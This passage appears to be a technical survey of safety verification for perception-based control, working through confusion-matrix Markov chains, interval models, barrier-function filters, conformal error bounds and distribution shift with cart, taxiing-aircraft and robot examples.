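Suppose engineers take 1,000 pictures at each of three distances from the wall, 10, 8 and 6 m, and the cart's detector wrongly returns more than 10 m for 200, 50 and 10 of them, respectively. The cart therefore moves forward with probability 20%, 5% and 1% at these distances.

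*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) gives an algorithm that combines such a matrix with a controller. For each state and each possible estimate of it, the algorithm finds the state that the controller's response leads to and adds the estimate's probability to that transition. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability of a violation.

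For the cart, let vₖ(d) be the probability that it crosses its 5 m limit within k steps from distance d. With v₀ = 0, the chain gives

- vₖ(6) = 0.01 + 0.99·vₖ₋₁(6)
- vₖ(8) = 0.05·vₖ₋₁(6) + 0.95·vₖ₋₁(8)
- vₖ(10) = 0.2·vₖ₋₁(8) + 0.8·vₖ₋₁(10)

A cart that starts at 10 m crosses the limit within three steps with probability 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.01%. The probability rises to 4.3% within 20 steps, because a stopped cart takes a new picture at every step and each picture is another chance for an error.

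The calculation also works in reverse. Mitra and colleagues describe PACTI, a tool that takes the required probability of success for the whole system and derives a probabilistic perception contract, which is a condition on the confusion matrix. For example, if a cart stands at 6 m for 20 steps and its risk must not exceed 1%, the detector may miss the hazard in at most 0.05% of pictures.

### The taxiing aircraft

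Before they developed assumption generation, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues built a Markov chain for the aircraft that taxis with TaxiNet (*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, 2023). They divided the distance from the centre line into five classes and the heading into three. The table shows the heading results for their 11,108 images.

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
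|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

The network classified the heading correctly in 70% of the images and the distance in 62%. The following example uses the published probabilities to show how such errors lead to a violation. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. With probability 0.842 × 0.304, or about 26%, the network classifies the position correctly but the heading as left, so the controller turns the aircraft right. The aircraft is now to the right of the line and points right. With probability 0.339 × 0.107, or 3.6%, the network then classifies the position as on the line and the heading as left. The controller turns the aircraft right again, and the heading exceeds the 35° limit. This sequence has a probability of 0.93%, and all two-step sequences that exceed the heading limit have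 a total probability of 0.98%.

To reduce the risk, Păsăreanu and colleagues added a run-time guard that rejects images the network will probably misread. A learning program had searched 5,554 other images for patterns of neuron activity that accompany errors of more than 1 m or 5°. If a new image matches a selected pattern, the system takes another image, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and heading accuracy on those was 76%. With the probabilities for accepted images, the two-step risk falls from 0.98% to about 0.43%.

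Under this model, ten rejections in a row have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But the ten images are taken from the same spot, moments apart. If low sun causes the first rejection, it will probably cause the other nine too, and the aircraft will abort far more often than the model predicts.

The counts are also only a sample, so the true probabilities may differ from them. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore used the tool FACT, which writes the violation probability as a formula in the unknown transition probabilities. FACT calculates a confidence interval for each transition probability, then finds the smallest and largest values the formula can take within those intervals. It is much slower than the model checker PRISM, which evaluated a horizon of 30 in less than 0.1 seconds. FACT could not get beyond a horizon of 4 in two hours.

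Even for that horizon, they had to leave out transitions that never occurred in the data, such as a left heading reported as right. But with no occurrences in 2,101 images, the true rate could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. In the one case where they could include the missing transitions, the interval hardly changed. The intervals account only for sampling error, and the analysis still assumes that the images are independent draws from a distribution that stays the same in use.

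### Object detectors

In the 2021 paper by Badithela and colleagues, a car has to stop just before a crossing if a pedestrian is waiting, and must not stop otherwise. They found that the detector with the highest recall, the share of pedestrians it detects, doesn't always give the car the best chance of meeting this requirement. Tuning a detector to miss fewer pedestrians usually causes more false alarms, and a needless stop violates the requirement.

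An ordinary confusion matrix also treats detections the same whether the object is 5 m or 50 m away. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2022) and its later version propose using a separate matrix for each range of distances. They also propose replacing object classes such as "pedestrian" with propositions that the planner uses, such as "there is a pedestrian".

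Suppose three people wait at the crossing and the detector misses each pedestrian with probability 10%. If the misses are independent, it misses at least one person with probability 27%, but all three with probability only 0.1%. A car that stops before the crossing if it detects any pedestrian fails only when the detector misses all three. The 27% figure therefore greatly overstates the probability of failure, while 0.1% may understate it, because a detector may miss three people standing in the same shadow. A proposition-labelled matrix avoids the multiplication because it directly records how often the detector misses everyone in a frame.

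Badithela's thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* reports that such matrices, built from the nuScenes dataset of recorded driving scenes, give less conservative results for the car and pedestrian. The propositions account for dependence between objects in the same frame, but the Markov chain still treats successive frames as independent.

### Errors that depend on one another

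A Markov chain multiplies probabilities along a path. This is correct only if, once the true state is known, an error at one step doesn't change the probability of an error at the next. That condition is doubtful. The stopped cart, for example, photographs the same wall from the same spot, so a shadow that causes one detector error will probably cause another.

Suppose a detector misses a hazard in 1% of frames. In the first case, a vehicle spends 20 frames in a position where a single miss causes an accident, like the cart at 6 m. If the errors are independent, the probability of an accident is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%. If they are fully persistent, the detector is either wrong in all 20 frames or right in all of them, and the probability is 1%.

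In the second case, a vehicle has three frames in which to notice an obstacle and hits it only if the detector misses it in all three. The probability of a collision is now 0.01³, or one in a million, if errors are independent, but it is again 1%, or 10,000 times higher, if errors are fully persistent.

The table adds an intermediate example in which one run in ten takes place in fog. The detector independently misses 10% of frames in fog and none in clear air. The last column shows the range that a 1% miss rate allows when nothing is known about the dependence.

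| | Independent | Fog in 10% of runs | Fully persistent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One miss in 20 frames is fatal | 18.2% | 8.8% | 1% | 1% to 20% |
| Only three misses in three frames are fatal | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% | 0% to 1% |

Independent misses thus give close to the highest accident probability when one miss is fatal, but close to the lowest when an accident needs several misses. This is a problem for engineers, who often make a detector safer by requiring several frames to agree. The taxiing aircraft needed two misreadings to exceed its heading limit, and the network wrongly reported "left" both times. If the same conditions cause both misreadings, the probability of that sequence could be as high as 3.6% instead of 0.93%.

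Engineers can test for dependence between misses by using recorded runs to compare the miss rate immediately after a miss with the overall miss rate in the same state. A confusion matrix isn't enough for this test, because it doesn't record the order of the frames. If the rates differ, engineers can add the cause to the chain as another state variable. In the example, a chain that includes fog gives the correct 8.8%. Adding a variable works only for causes that someone has identified and labelled, whereas a conformal bound calibrated on whole runs allows for any dependence within a run.

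### Intervals in place of probabilities

Peper and colleagues include sampling error in the model itself by using an interval Markov decision process. Unlike a Markov chain, this model gives each estimated probability as a range instead of a single value, and it allows some transitions to have several possible outcomes with no probabilities attached. The method needs these transitions because it divides the state space into tiles, and two cars in the same tile can receive the same command and end up in different tiles.

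The first step, abstraction, collects estimates in every tile and calculates an exact binomial confidence interval for the probability of each estimate. The second step, worst-case model checking, searches all probabilities within the intervals and all unresolved outcomes for the combination that makes the system least likely to meet its requirement.

For the cart, 10 misses in 1,000 pictures at 6 m give a 95% interval of 0.48% to 1.83% for the miss probability. If the miss probabilities at all three distances are at the top of their intervals, the risk over 20 steps rises from 4.3% to about 9.7%.

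The guarantee has two levels. Let 1 − β be the worst-case probability of success that the model checker finds, and let 1 − α be the confidence that the intervals contain the true probabilities. The first theorem then says

P(the system meets its requirement in at least a share 1 − β of runs) ≥ 1 − α,

where the outer probability is over the draw of the training data. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the real system is one of those the model checker considered, so it can't do worse than the worst of them.

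However, the published algorithm doesn't establish the stated confidence. It corrects α for the number of possible estimates within a tile, but not for the number of tiles. The theorem holds only if the intervals in every tile are all correct at once, so the algorithm would also have to divide α by the number of tiles, which would widen the intervals. It also calculates intervals only for estimates that occurred at least once in the samples, and an estimate with a true probability of 1% is absent from 100 samples about 37% of the time.

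The intervals don't remove the independence assumption either, since the model draws new surroundings at every step. They would cover persistent fog if they were wide enough to contain the miss rate in every kind of weather. In the earlier example, the interval would have to run from 0% to 10%, and the worst-case risk over 20 critical frames would become 88%.

### Validation in a new environment

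The third step tests whether the intervals still apply in a new environment. Peper and colleagues collect labelled runs there and use Bayesian statistics, which express uncertainty about an unknown quantity as degrees of belief. In each tile they start with a uniform prior, which treats all combinations of estimate probabilities as equally plausible, and update it with the new counts. The *conformance confidence* of a tile is the resulting degree of belief that its estimate probabilities in the new environment lie within the old intervals.

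Suppose engineers take 100 pictures at 6 m in another building and the detector misses the hazard in one of them. The observed miss rate is 1%, as before, but the conformance confidence is only about 47% because 100 pictures are too few to establish that the true rate lies between 0.48% and 1.83%. A low conformance confidence can therefore mean that the environment has changed or that there is too little data.

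Peper and colleagues use the median confidence over all tiles as the value for the whole system. They prefer it to the minimum because a tile with little data can have a very low confidence. But their second theorem, which extends the guarantee to the new environment, requires the probabilities in all tiles to lie within their intervals, and the median doesn't depend on how low the confidences below it are. Even the minimum would be too high, because the method updates each tile separately, which makes the belief that all the tiles conform the product of their confidences. For 20 tiles at 78% each, that product is below 1%.

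### The two case studies

In the first case study, a simulated agent must move from (0, 0) to within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in fewer than 100 steps, without hitting barriers at x = 12 and y = 12. The agent knows its own position, but its estimate of the waypoint's position is noisy. Peper and colleagues divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each, which produced a model with about 16,000 transitions.

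With α = 0.05, the proven probability of success ranged from 69% for a start at (0, 0) to 84% for a start at (7.5, 7.5). In simulations without a shift, the agent always succeeded, so the bounds are valid but loose. They also depend heavily on tile size. In a separate test, the proven probability rose from 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide to 69.5% at 0.75 units and 99.98% at 0.5 units. (The main results also used 0.5-unit tiles and α = 0.05, so some other setting must have differed.)

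To test the validation step, they added a constant bias to the estimates and collected 1,000 runs in each environment.

| | Four datasets without bias | Ten environments with bias |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0 | 2.45 to 3.00 units |
| Runs that succeeded | 100% | 50.5% down to 2.5% |
| Median conformance confidence | 65% to 78% | 0% |

The separation is perfect, but the test was easy because Peper and colleagues counted an environment as shifted only if its success rate was clearly below 58%, the bottom of the range the model allowed. They excluded smaller biases because they couldn't classify them conclusively. The results therefore don't show whether the method would detect a bias that reduces success from 100% to 70%.

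The second case study is the mountain car again, with random noise in the images. The car has to reach position 0.45 within 200 steps. With 1,008 tiles and 100 images in each, the model had about 23,000 transitions and took roughly 300 seconds to build. The proven probability of success was 99.91% from two starting states, one at position 0.2 with velocity 0.07 and one at position 0.3 with velocity 0.06. Both are much easier than a start in the valley, where the reachability experiments began, because the car is already moving towards the goal at or near its top speed and could arrive within a few steps.

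Validation of the vision-based example used 50 new runs with the same image noise, so it did not test a changed environment. In both case studies, a smaller α widened the intervals. Wider intervals are easier to satisfy, which raised the conformance confidence, but they also include worse probabilities, which lowered the probability of success that the model checker could prove.

### Three different probabilities

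The method produces three numbers, and each refers to something different:

- α is the error rate of a statistical procedure. If engineers collected training data many times, the intervals should fail to contain the true probabilities in at most a share α of the attempts.
- β is a limit on how often runs fail, provided that the real probabilities lie within the intervals.
- γ is a degree of belief. Given the prior and the validation data, it is the remaining doubt that the new environment's probabilities lie within the intervals.

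Multiplying 1 − α, 1 − β and 1 − γ to get a single "probability of safety" would be a mistake. Whether the intervals were right about the old environment doesn't matter for the new one, so α affects only their width, and the second theorem contains only β and γ. As printed, the theorem takes the outer probability over the validation data, although γ is a belief formed after those data are fixed. Treating this belief as a long-run frequency would need a separate proof.

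Someone who accepts the prior can combine β and γ for a single run. If the prior probability that all the tiles conform is 78% and the proven success rate is 69%, the next run will succeed with probability at least 0.78 × 0.69, or about 54%. But β and γ have different effects over many runs. Suppose both are 1%. If the new environment conforms, the expected number of failures in 100 runs is at most one, but if it doesn't, the model gives no guarantee for any of those runs.

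## Controllers that act on the bound, and the shift they cause

Reachability analysis and model checking examine a finished controller. Engineers can also build an error bound into the controller, so that it keeps a larger distance from danger when its estimates are less reliable. This makes the machine safer as long as the bound holds, but changing the controller can change the detector's errors.

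### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h assigns a number to every state, with h(x) ≥ 0 exactly when x is safe. If the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u under the command u, then h changes at the rate ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u). At every safe state, there must be a command for which

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The value of h may fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it can't fall at all. The safe set is therefore an invariant for any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the condition. A safety filter applies the condition to an ordinary controller by replacing each of its commands with the nearest one that satisfies it.

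Suppose the cart can drive towards the wall at any speed u, so d falls by u metres per second. With h = d − 5 and α(h) = h, the condition becomes u ≤ d − 5. The cart may drive at up to 5 m/s when 10 m from the wall and up to 1 m/s when 6 m away, and it has to stop at 5 m. If the filter uses an estimate that is always 1 m too high, the cart can keep rolling until it is just over 4 m from the wall.

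### Allowing for errors in the estimate

In 2020, Dean and colleagues proposed a stricter condition that the command must satisfy at every state consistent with the estimate. If d̂ is 10 m and may be off by 1 m, the true distance could be between 9 and 11 m. The 9 m case gives the lowest speed limit, 4 m/s.

It is difficult to check every consistent state for most systems, so their *measurement-robust* control barrier function uses a simpler condition that is at least as strict. Let ε be the largest possible error for the current image. Let L₁, L₂ and L₃ limit how fast ∇h·f, α(h) and ∇h·g change per unit of distance between states. The command then has to satisfy

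∇h(x̂)·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖).

The ordinary condition requires only that the left side be at least zero. Moving from x̂ to the true state, at most ε away, lowers the left side by at most the value of the right side, so the ordinary condition holds at the true state. For the cart, L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ is 1, which gives the speed limit d̂ − 5 − ε.

Near the edge of the safe set, the filter may have no permitted command. If d̂ = 5.5 m and ε = 1 m, the speed limit is −0.5 m/s, so the cart has to back away, which it can't do without a reverse gear. In practice, Dean and colleagues let the filter break the condition at a high penalty. The filter then always finds a command, but that command may be unsafe.

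They also calculate how large the errors can be at each safe state before this problem can arise. For a cart that can't reverse, ε must be less than (d − 5)/2. This amounts to a perception contract whose tolerance shrinks to zero at the 5 m limit. They recommend collecting more training images at states where the tolerance is small.

They tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to stay upright. When every reading of the pitch angle was 0.2 too low, an ordinary barrier filter let the vehicle leave the safe set, while the robust filter kept it inside. The same happened when a regression model trained on 800 images estimated the position and pitch. Each comparison shows only one run per filter. In the robust filter's run with the camera, the largest error was 0.201, slightly more than the 0.2 the filter allowed for, so the safety theorem doesn't strictly apply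 to that run.

### A conformal bound in the filter

The robust condition needs a value for ε. Yang, Pappas and colleagues obtained one by calibration in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (2023). They placed a grid over the workspace, took repeated noisy sensor readings at each grid point and calculated a separate conformal bound there. The largest of these bounds, plus an allowance for the grid spacing, applies to the whole workspace. The allowance covers gradual changes in the sensor readings and the network's output, but not noise that is worse between the grid points than at them.

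The controller holds each command for a short time, so its margin has to cover both the error bound and the distance the vehicle can travel before the next command.

The test used a simulated small racing car in a corridor 1.5 m wide. A network estimated the car's position and heading from 64 noisy laser distances. The error bound was 0.34, with a coverage target of 75%, and the margin was 0.35. Over 100 runs of 30 seconds each, the car stayed safe in 93% of runs with the robust filter and in 16% with a filter that treated the estimate as the true state.

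The proven guarantee is far weaker than 93%, at 75% for a single command and 0.75ᵐ for m commands, assuming failures at different commands are independent. The gap between the margin and the error bound is so small that, at a top speed of about 1.4 m/s, the car needs a new command every 7 milliseconds, or about 4,200 commands per run. The guarantee for a whole run is therefore practically zero. Raising it to 95% would require an error level of about 0.0012% per command, which would require more than 80,000 readings at every grid point.

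### A separate margin for each region

A single bound has to cover the worst place in the workspace. Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, let the bound vary for a simulated follower robot that has to keep its leader in camera view. Estimates are least accurate when the leader is near the edge of the view, where errors are also most dangerous.

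The method divides the states into three regions according to how close the robot is to breaking a constraint. As in the reachability work, a run's score for a region is its largest error there, but these regions depend on the estimated state, so the robot can always determine which bound applies. The bounds are calibrated on 450 runs, with error levels of 1% in the most dangerous region, 10% in the middle one and 45% in the safest. The filter then reduces each barrier value by the largest change that an error within the current bound could cause.

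| Bound used by the filter | Successful runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Single bound from the safest region | 23 |
| Single bound from the most dangerous region | 73 |
| Separate bound for each region | 95 |

With the larger of the two single bounds, the filter often had no permitted command. No baseline used a single bound calibrated on all regions together, so the comparison is only with two extremes.

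The proven success rate is 44%, because the three error levels add up to 56%. Suganda and Hu point out that an excessive error far from the limits rarely causes a violation, which may well explain most of the difference. But the proof also assumes the estimate follows the robots' equations of motion. In the experiment, the network could report the leader's bearing only as one of 21 values, so the estimate moved in jumps.

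### Planning a path with better perception

A planner can also choose a path on which perception errors are small. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses an error bound b(x) that varies with the state. Its planner optimises a path and a feedback rule together, and calculates a tube around the path that contains every state the errors could lead to. The whole tube must satisfy the safety constraints, and the planner penalises wide tubes. Because the tube is narrower where b(x) is low, the planner may take a detour to get better images.

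In one simulated task, a car had to cross a car park watched by an overhead camera, with an almost opaque patch over the middle of the scene. The planner took the car around the patch, while a baseline that assumed perfect perception when choosing a path kept it under the patch for longer. Another baseline looked for better perception but kept no safety margin. The table gives the share of 750 runs per task that reached the goal without a collision.

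| | VISION-SLS | Assumes perfect perception | No safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, partly dark area | 100% | 90.1% | 87.7% |
| Car, overhead camera | 98.5% | 93.5% | 48.1% |
| Quadrotor, onboard camera | 100% | 100% | 29.5% |
| Humanoid, no camera | 100% | 100% | 2% |

The safety margin evidently mattered more than the choice of path, which made no difference to the success rate in two of the four tasks. In Yang and colleagues' racing-car setting, the new method kept the car safe in 100% of runs, compared with 93% in the earlier paper. A real wheeled robot also completed all three of its runs safely.

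Leeman and colleagues obtain the bound b(x) by fitting a polynomial meant to lie above the recorded errors, with a penalty for each exception, rather than by conformal prediction. At 500 random test states, the bound covered 91.4% of the errors after calibration on 50 examples and 99% after calibration on 500. However, the safety proof requires the bound to hold at every step. If 1% of errors exceed it, independently of one another, at least one will do so in 26% of 30-step runs.

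### How the bound changes the errors

The guarantee of Suganda and Hu assumes that the new run and the calibration runs come from the same controller. But their final controller can't have produced the first calibration runs, because it needs the bounds before it can operate. The paper doesn't state which controller did. The difficulty is a general one:

1. Engineers measure the detector's errors on runs with one controller.
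2. The bound they calculate from these runs changes the controller.
3. The new controller takes the system to different states, or keeps it in the same states for longer or shorter periods.
4. The errors depend on the state, so the errors in new runs have a different distribution. The calibration runs are no longer exchangeable with the new ones.

The cart that moves 2 m whenever d̂ exceeds 10 m shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every run starts at 14.5 m and lasts 20 steps, and the track is poorly lit between 10 and 12 m. The detector overestimates the first distance by 1 m and is exact after that, except in the poorly lit stretch. There, each picture independently has a 4% chance of producing a 4 m overestimate. The cart moves to 12.5 m, 10.5 m and 8.5 m, where it stops. It takes one picture in the poorly lit stretch, at 10.5 m, so 96% of runs contain no error above 1 m. With enough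 calibration runs, the 95% bound is therefore 1 m.

The engineers now make the controller subtract 1 m from every estimate. The cart stops at 10.5 m, because 10.5 − 1 is less than 10, and it can take up to 18 pictures in the poorly lit stretch. The probability that at least one of them is off by 4 m is 1 − 0.96¹⁸, or 52%. The 1 m bound was calibrated to hold in 95% of runs, but it now holds in only 48%, although the lighting and the detector haven't changed. These errors don't cause an accident, since they only make the cart continue to 8.5 m.

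A planner that favours low error bounds can cause a shift in the same way. The 99% coverage that Leeman and colleagues measured is an average over random states, but the planner may favour paths through areas where the polynomial is too low.

### Bounds that don't depend on the controller

This problem doesn't arise if a contract holds for every possible error at every state in a region. The contract then applies regardless of how often the controlled system visits each state or how long it stays there, as long as it remains in the region. Santa Cruz and colleagues prove a bound of this kind from the camera's geometry.

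The grid method of Yang and colleagues gives a probabilistic version. At each state, an estimate is within the bound with probability at least 75%, whichever controller brought the car there. Vovk's result rules out such a guarantee without further assumptions. Yang and colleagues can give one because they assume limits on how fast the outputs change and can take repeated readings at any state they choose.

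But this guarantee covers one estimate at a time. In the cart example, every picture after the first has at least a 96% chance of an error below 4 m under both controllers. The share of runs without a 4 m error still falls from 96% to 48%, because the cart takes more pictures in the worst place.

For the same reason, giving the poorly lit stretch its own bound doesn't help if the score is the largest error made while the cart is there. A longer stay gives the detector more chances to make a large error, so the share of runs with a 4 m error there still rises from 4% to 52%. The regional scores of Suganda and Hu also depend on how long the robot stays in each region.

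Bounds for single pictures avoid this dependence on time, but only if the errors at a given state depend on nothing else that the new controller changes. If a faster controller blurs the pictures, a bound that depends only on distance is no longer valid, and speed must be added to the state. If the detector combines several pictures, its errors also depend on the path the cart took. Even a region's bound for single pictures holds only on average over the places in that region, and a new controller may stop where the errors are largest.

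### Recalibrating after each change

The engineers could record new runs with the more cautious cart. Because 52% of these runs contain a 4 m error, the new 95% bound is 4 m. If the controller subtracts 4 m from every estimate, the cart stops at 12.5 m, before the poorly lit stretch. The largest error in each run is then 1 m, so the next calibration gives a bound of 1 m and the cart goes back to stopping at 10.5 m. The bound alternates between 1 m and 4 m as long as the engineers keep updating the controller.

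Engineers can avoid this cycle of recalibration by fixing the margin before they calibrate. If they set it to 4 m, record runs with that controller and get an error bound of 1 m, the margin is large enough for that controller, and they can deploy it unchanged. The disadvantages are that the margin is larger than necessary and that they have to run the machine with each margin before they know whether it is sufficient. If they later reduce the margin to improve performance, they need new runs unless they can bound in advance how much the reduction will change the errors.

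### Limiting the effect of an update

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, calculate such a limit for a related problem, in which a car has to keep away from a pedestrian whose path it can predict only roughly. The uncertainty comes from the pedestrian's behaviour instead of perception errors, but the circularity is the same. The car's margin depends on how far pedestrians stray from the predicted path, and pedestrians react to how the car drives.

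The method starts with a radius r around the predicted path that is known to be large enough, and proceeds in episodes:

1. It plans the car's commands so that the car is safe wherever the pedestrian is within the radius r.
2. It carries out the plan many times and records the pedestrian's largest deviation from the predicted path in each run.
3. It calculates a conformal bound q on these deviations.
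4. It chooses a new radius r′ that covers q plus the largest additional deviation that the next plan could cause, and returns to step 1.

The additional deviation in step 4 depends on two constants. One limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift when the car's commands change by a given amount. The other limits how much the planned commands change when the radius changes by a given amount. Their product is κ, and the new radius has to satisfy

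r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

If q is at most r, the smallest solution is r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ). For example, with r = 2 m, q = 0.8 m and κ = 0.5, the new radius is 1.2 m. The radius shrinks by 0.8 m, which can increase the deviations by at most 0.4 m, and adding this increase to q gives 1.2 m. If q exceeds r, the radius must grow to (q − κr)/(1 − κ), which requires κ < 1.

The method applies adversarially robust conformal prediction, which keeps a bound valid under any change in the data up to a stated size. Here the new plan causes the change, rather than an attacker. In the main experiment, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence over the calibration runs that the next plan is safe in at least 90% of its runs. To reach this confidence with 1,000 runs, the method sets q to the 939th smallest deviation instead of about the 900th. The confidence applies to each update separately, not to a series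 of updates.

The theorem assumes that the random part of the pedestrian's behaviour has the same distribution whatever the car does, that a safe plan exists for the new radius, and that the two constants are valid limits. The paper allows engineers to estimate the constants from data, but then the guarantee is only as reliable as the estimates. The first constant also grows with the length of the run. If a difference between two pedestrian paths can increase by 5% at each step, the constant for 50 steps is about four times as large as it would be without this growth. For the radius to converge, κ must be below 1/3, and some radius must lead to a plan under which the true bound equals that radius.

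In the car and pedestrian simulation, the radius fell and settled at about 0.78. Coverage stayed at the 90% target, and the car's costs decreased. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrated in each episode but omitted the allowance for the change of plan, coverage fell almost to zero in the early episodes and recovered only after the radius had settled. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54 and coverage near zero.

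The second simulation is less informative about safety. A quadcopter had to fly past five others, and no collisions occurred with any of the methods because the others had learned to avoid it. The method reduced its radius from 8 m to 3.8 m after one update and to about 1 m after five, which let the quadcopter make faster progress. The convergence theorem didn't apply, because κ was 0.6. The method also used the largest of five separate 90% bounds, one for each of the other quadcopters, which guarantees 90% coverage for each of them but only 50% for all five at once.

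To adapt the method to a detector, engineers would need a limit on how much a new controller can increase the largest error in a run. The 2019 analysis by Dean, Matni and colleagues provides one if the errors change smoothly with the state, and its condition S·Φ < 1 plays much the same role as κ < 1. Another difficulty is that the theorem of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues applies to commands fixed before the run, whereas a detector's errors change the commands during the run.

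The cart has no such limit. It passes through the poorly lit stretch with a margin of 0.49 m but stops there with a margin of 0.50 m. A barrier filter that slows the cart gradually would remove this jump in the controller, but the errors could still increase abruptly where the poor light begins.

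## Environments that differ from the calibration data

Engineers can avoid the shift that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues studied by fixing the controller before they calibrate, but they can't control the weather. When the surroundings change, new runs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs, and the conformal theorem doesn't apply to them. Several methods replace exchangeability with a weaker assumption.

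### More fog, smaller bricks and simulated walls

In a *covariate shift*, some inputs become more or less common, but the relation between an image and the true value stays the same. For example, the cart may encounter fog more often in winter, but its detector makes the same error on a given foggy image as it did in summer.

The relation between a picture and the true distance can also change. Suppose the detector judges distance by the apparent size of the bricks, and a new hall has bricks half as large. A wall 6 m away then looks exactly like a wall 12 m away in the old hall, so the detector returns 12 m and the cart moves. Unlabelled pictures can't reveal this error, because each of them could have come from the old hall.

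Moving from a simulator to the real world can combine both changes, and real images may also contain effects the simulator never produces, such as lens flare.

Label shift is a separate case in which the share of hazards changes but hazardous frames look the same as before. A threshold calibrated only on hazards remains valid in this case. For other bounds, Angelopoulos and colleagues weight each calibration example by how much more or less common its label has become.

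### Reweighting the calibration runs

Suppose the cart's largest overestimate in a run is spread evenly between 0 and 1 m in clear air, and between 1 and 5 m in fog. If there are many calibration runs and 10% of them are foggy, the 95% bound is 3 m, because half the foggy runs, or 5% of all runs, exceed it. This bound just satisfies the cart's 3 m contract. If 20% of runs in deployment are foggy, 10% of all runs exceed 3 m, and coverage falls to 90%.

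Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for such a change with the likelihood ratio w(x), which is the probability of the input x in use divided by its probability in calibration. Calibration run i gets the weight

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(xₙ₊₁)),

where xₙ₊₁ is the new input. The bound is the smallest q for which the calibration runs with scores up to q have a total weight of at least 1 − α. If even all the calibration runs together weigh less than that, the bound is infinite.

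In the example, each foggy run has a ratio of 20%/10% = 2, and each clear run has a ratio of 80%/90%, or about 0.89. Foggy runs now make up 20% of the total weight, so only a quarter of them may exceed the bound. Raising the bound to 4 m restores 95% coverage, but the contract allows only 3 m. Reweighting therefore shows that the old proof no longer supports the 95% claim, but it doesn't make the cart safer.

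Weighted conformal prediction replaces exchangeability with three assumptions. The relation between inputs and errors must be the same in calibration and in use, the ratio of each input's probability density in use to its density in calibration must be known, and every condition that occurs in use must have had some chance of occurring in calibration.

Weighting the runs also makes the calibration set less informative, because a few heavily weighted runs can dominate the result. With 99 calibration runs of weight 1, a new run of weight 6 gets an infinite 95% bound, since its weight is more than 5% of the total. A common estimate of the effective number of runs is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. For 999 runs with 10% fog, this is about 900.

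Some guarantees depend on the largest ratio instead, which can make them much weaker. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 for one small group of inputs and about 0.99 for all others. A guarantee that scales with the largest ratio is then as weak as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller.

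Tibshirani and colleagues tested reweighting on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, each described by five numbers, with a coverage target of 90%. When they resampled the test data to create a covariate shift, average coverage over 5,000 random splits fell from 90.2% to 82.2%. Weights based on the true ratio raised it to 90.8%.

Tibshirani and colleagues also estimated the ratio without labels, by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p̂ of being new, the input's weight is p̂/(1 − p̂). Average coverage with these weights was 91.0%. Even with only five numbers per input, one type of classifier sometimes gave p̂ = 1, which made the weight infinite, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

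This problem is likely to be much worse for images. A classifier may recognise every picture of a new building by the colour of the floor, even if that colour does not affect the detector. The calibration pictures then appear almost useless according to the estimated weights.

Engineers can do better if they know what has changed. Tibshirani and colleagues show that if only a simple cause of the images has changed, and each value of the cause still produces the same kinds of images, the ratio for the images reduces to the ratio for the cause. In the cart example, the weights of 2 and 0.89 were calculated from how often fog occurs in calibration and in use, without comparing any images.

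If the cart can recognise fog during a run, a separate bound for each kind of weather is better still. In the example, the bounds are 4.8 m in fog and 0.95 m in clear air. Each has 95% coverage however often fog occurs, but needs enough calibration runs in its kind of weather.

### When only the size of the change is known

Engineers may not know which conditions will become more common, but they may be willing to assume a limit on the overall change. The simplest limit uses the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance between the calibration and new distributions is 0.03, no event's probability changes by more than 3 percentage points. A 95% run-level bound then covers at least 92% of new runs.

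Correia and Louizos (2025) give a short proof in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. For a fixed calibration set, the bound q is also fixed, and the probability that a new score is at most q falls by at most 0.03 when the distribution changes. This is true for every calibration set, so it's also true on average. The proof assumes that the new run is independent of the calibration runs.

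If fog rises from 10% to 13% of the cart's runs, the distance is 0.03. Actual coverage is 93.5%, because only half the foggy runs exceed the bound.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general result, in which the calibration runs may also differ from one another. The engineers give run i a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. Let Dᵢ be the total variation distance between the whole sequence of runs and the same sequence with run i and the new run swapped. Then

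loss of coverage ≤ (w₁D₁ + … + wₙDₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

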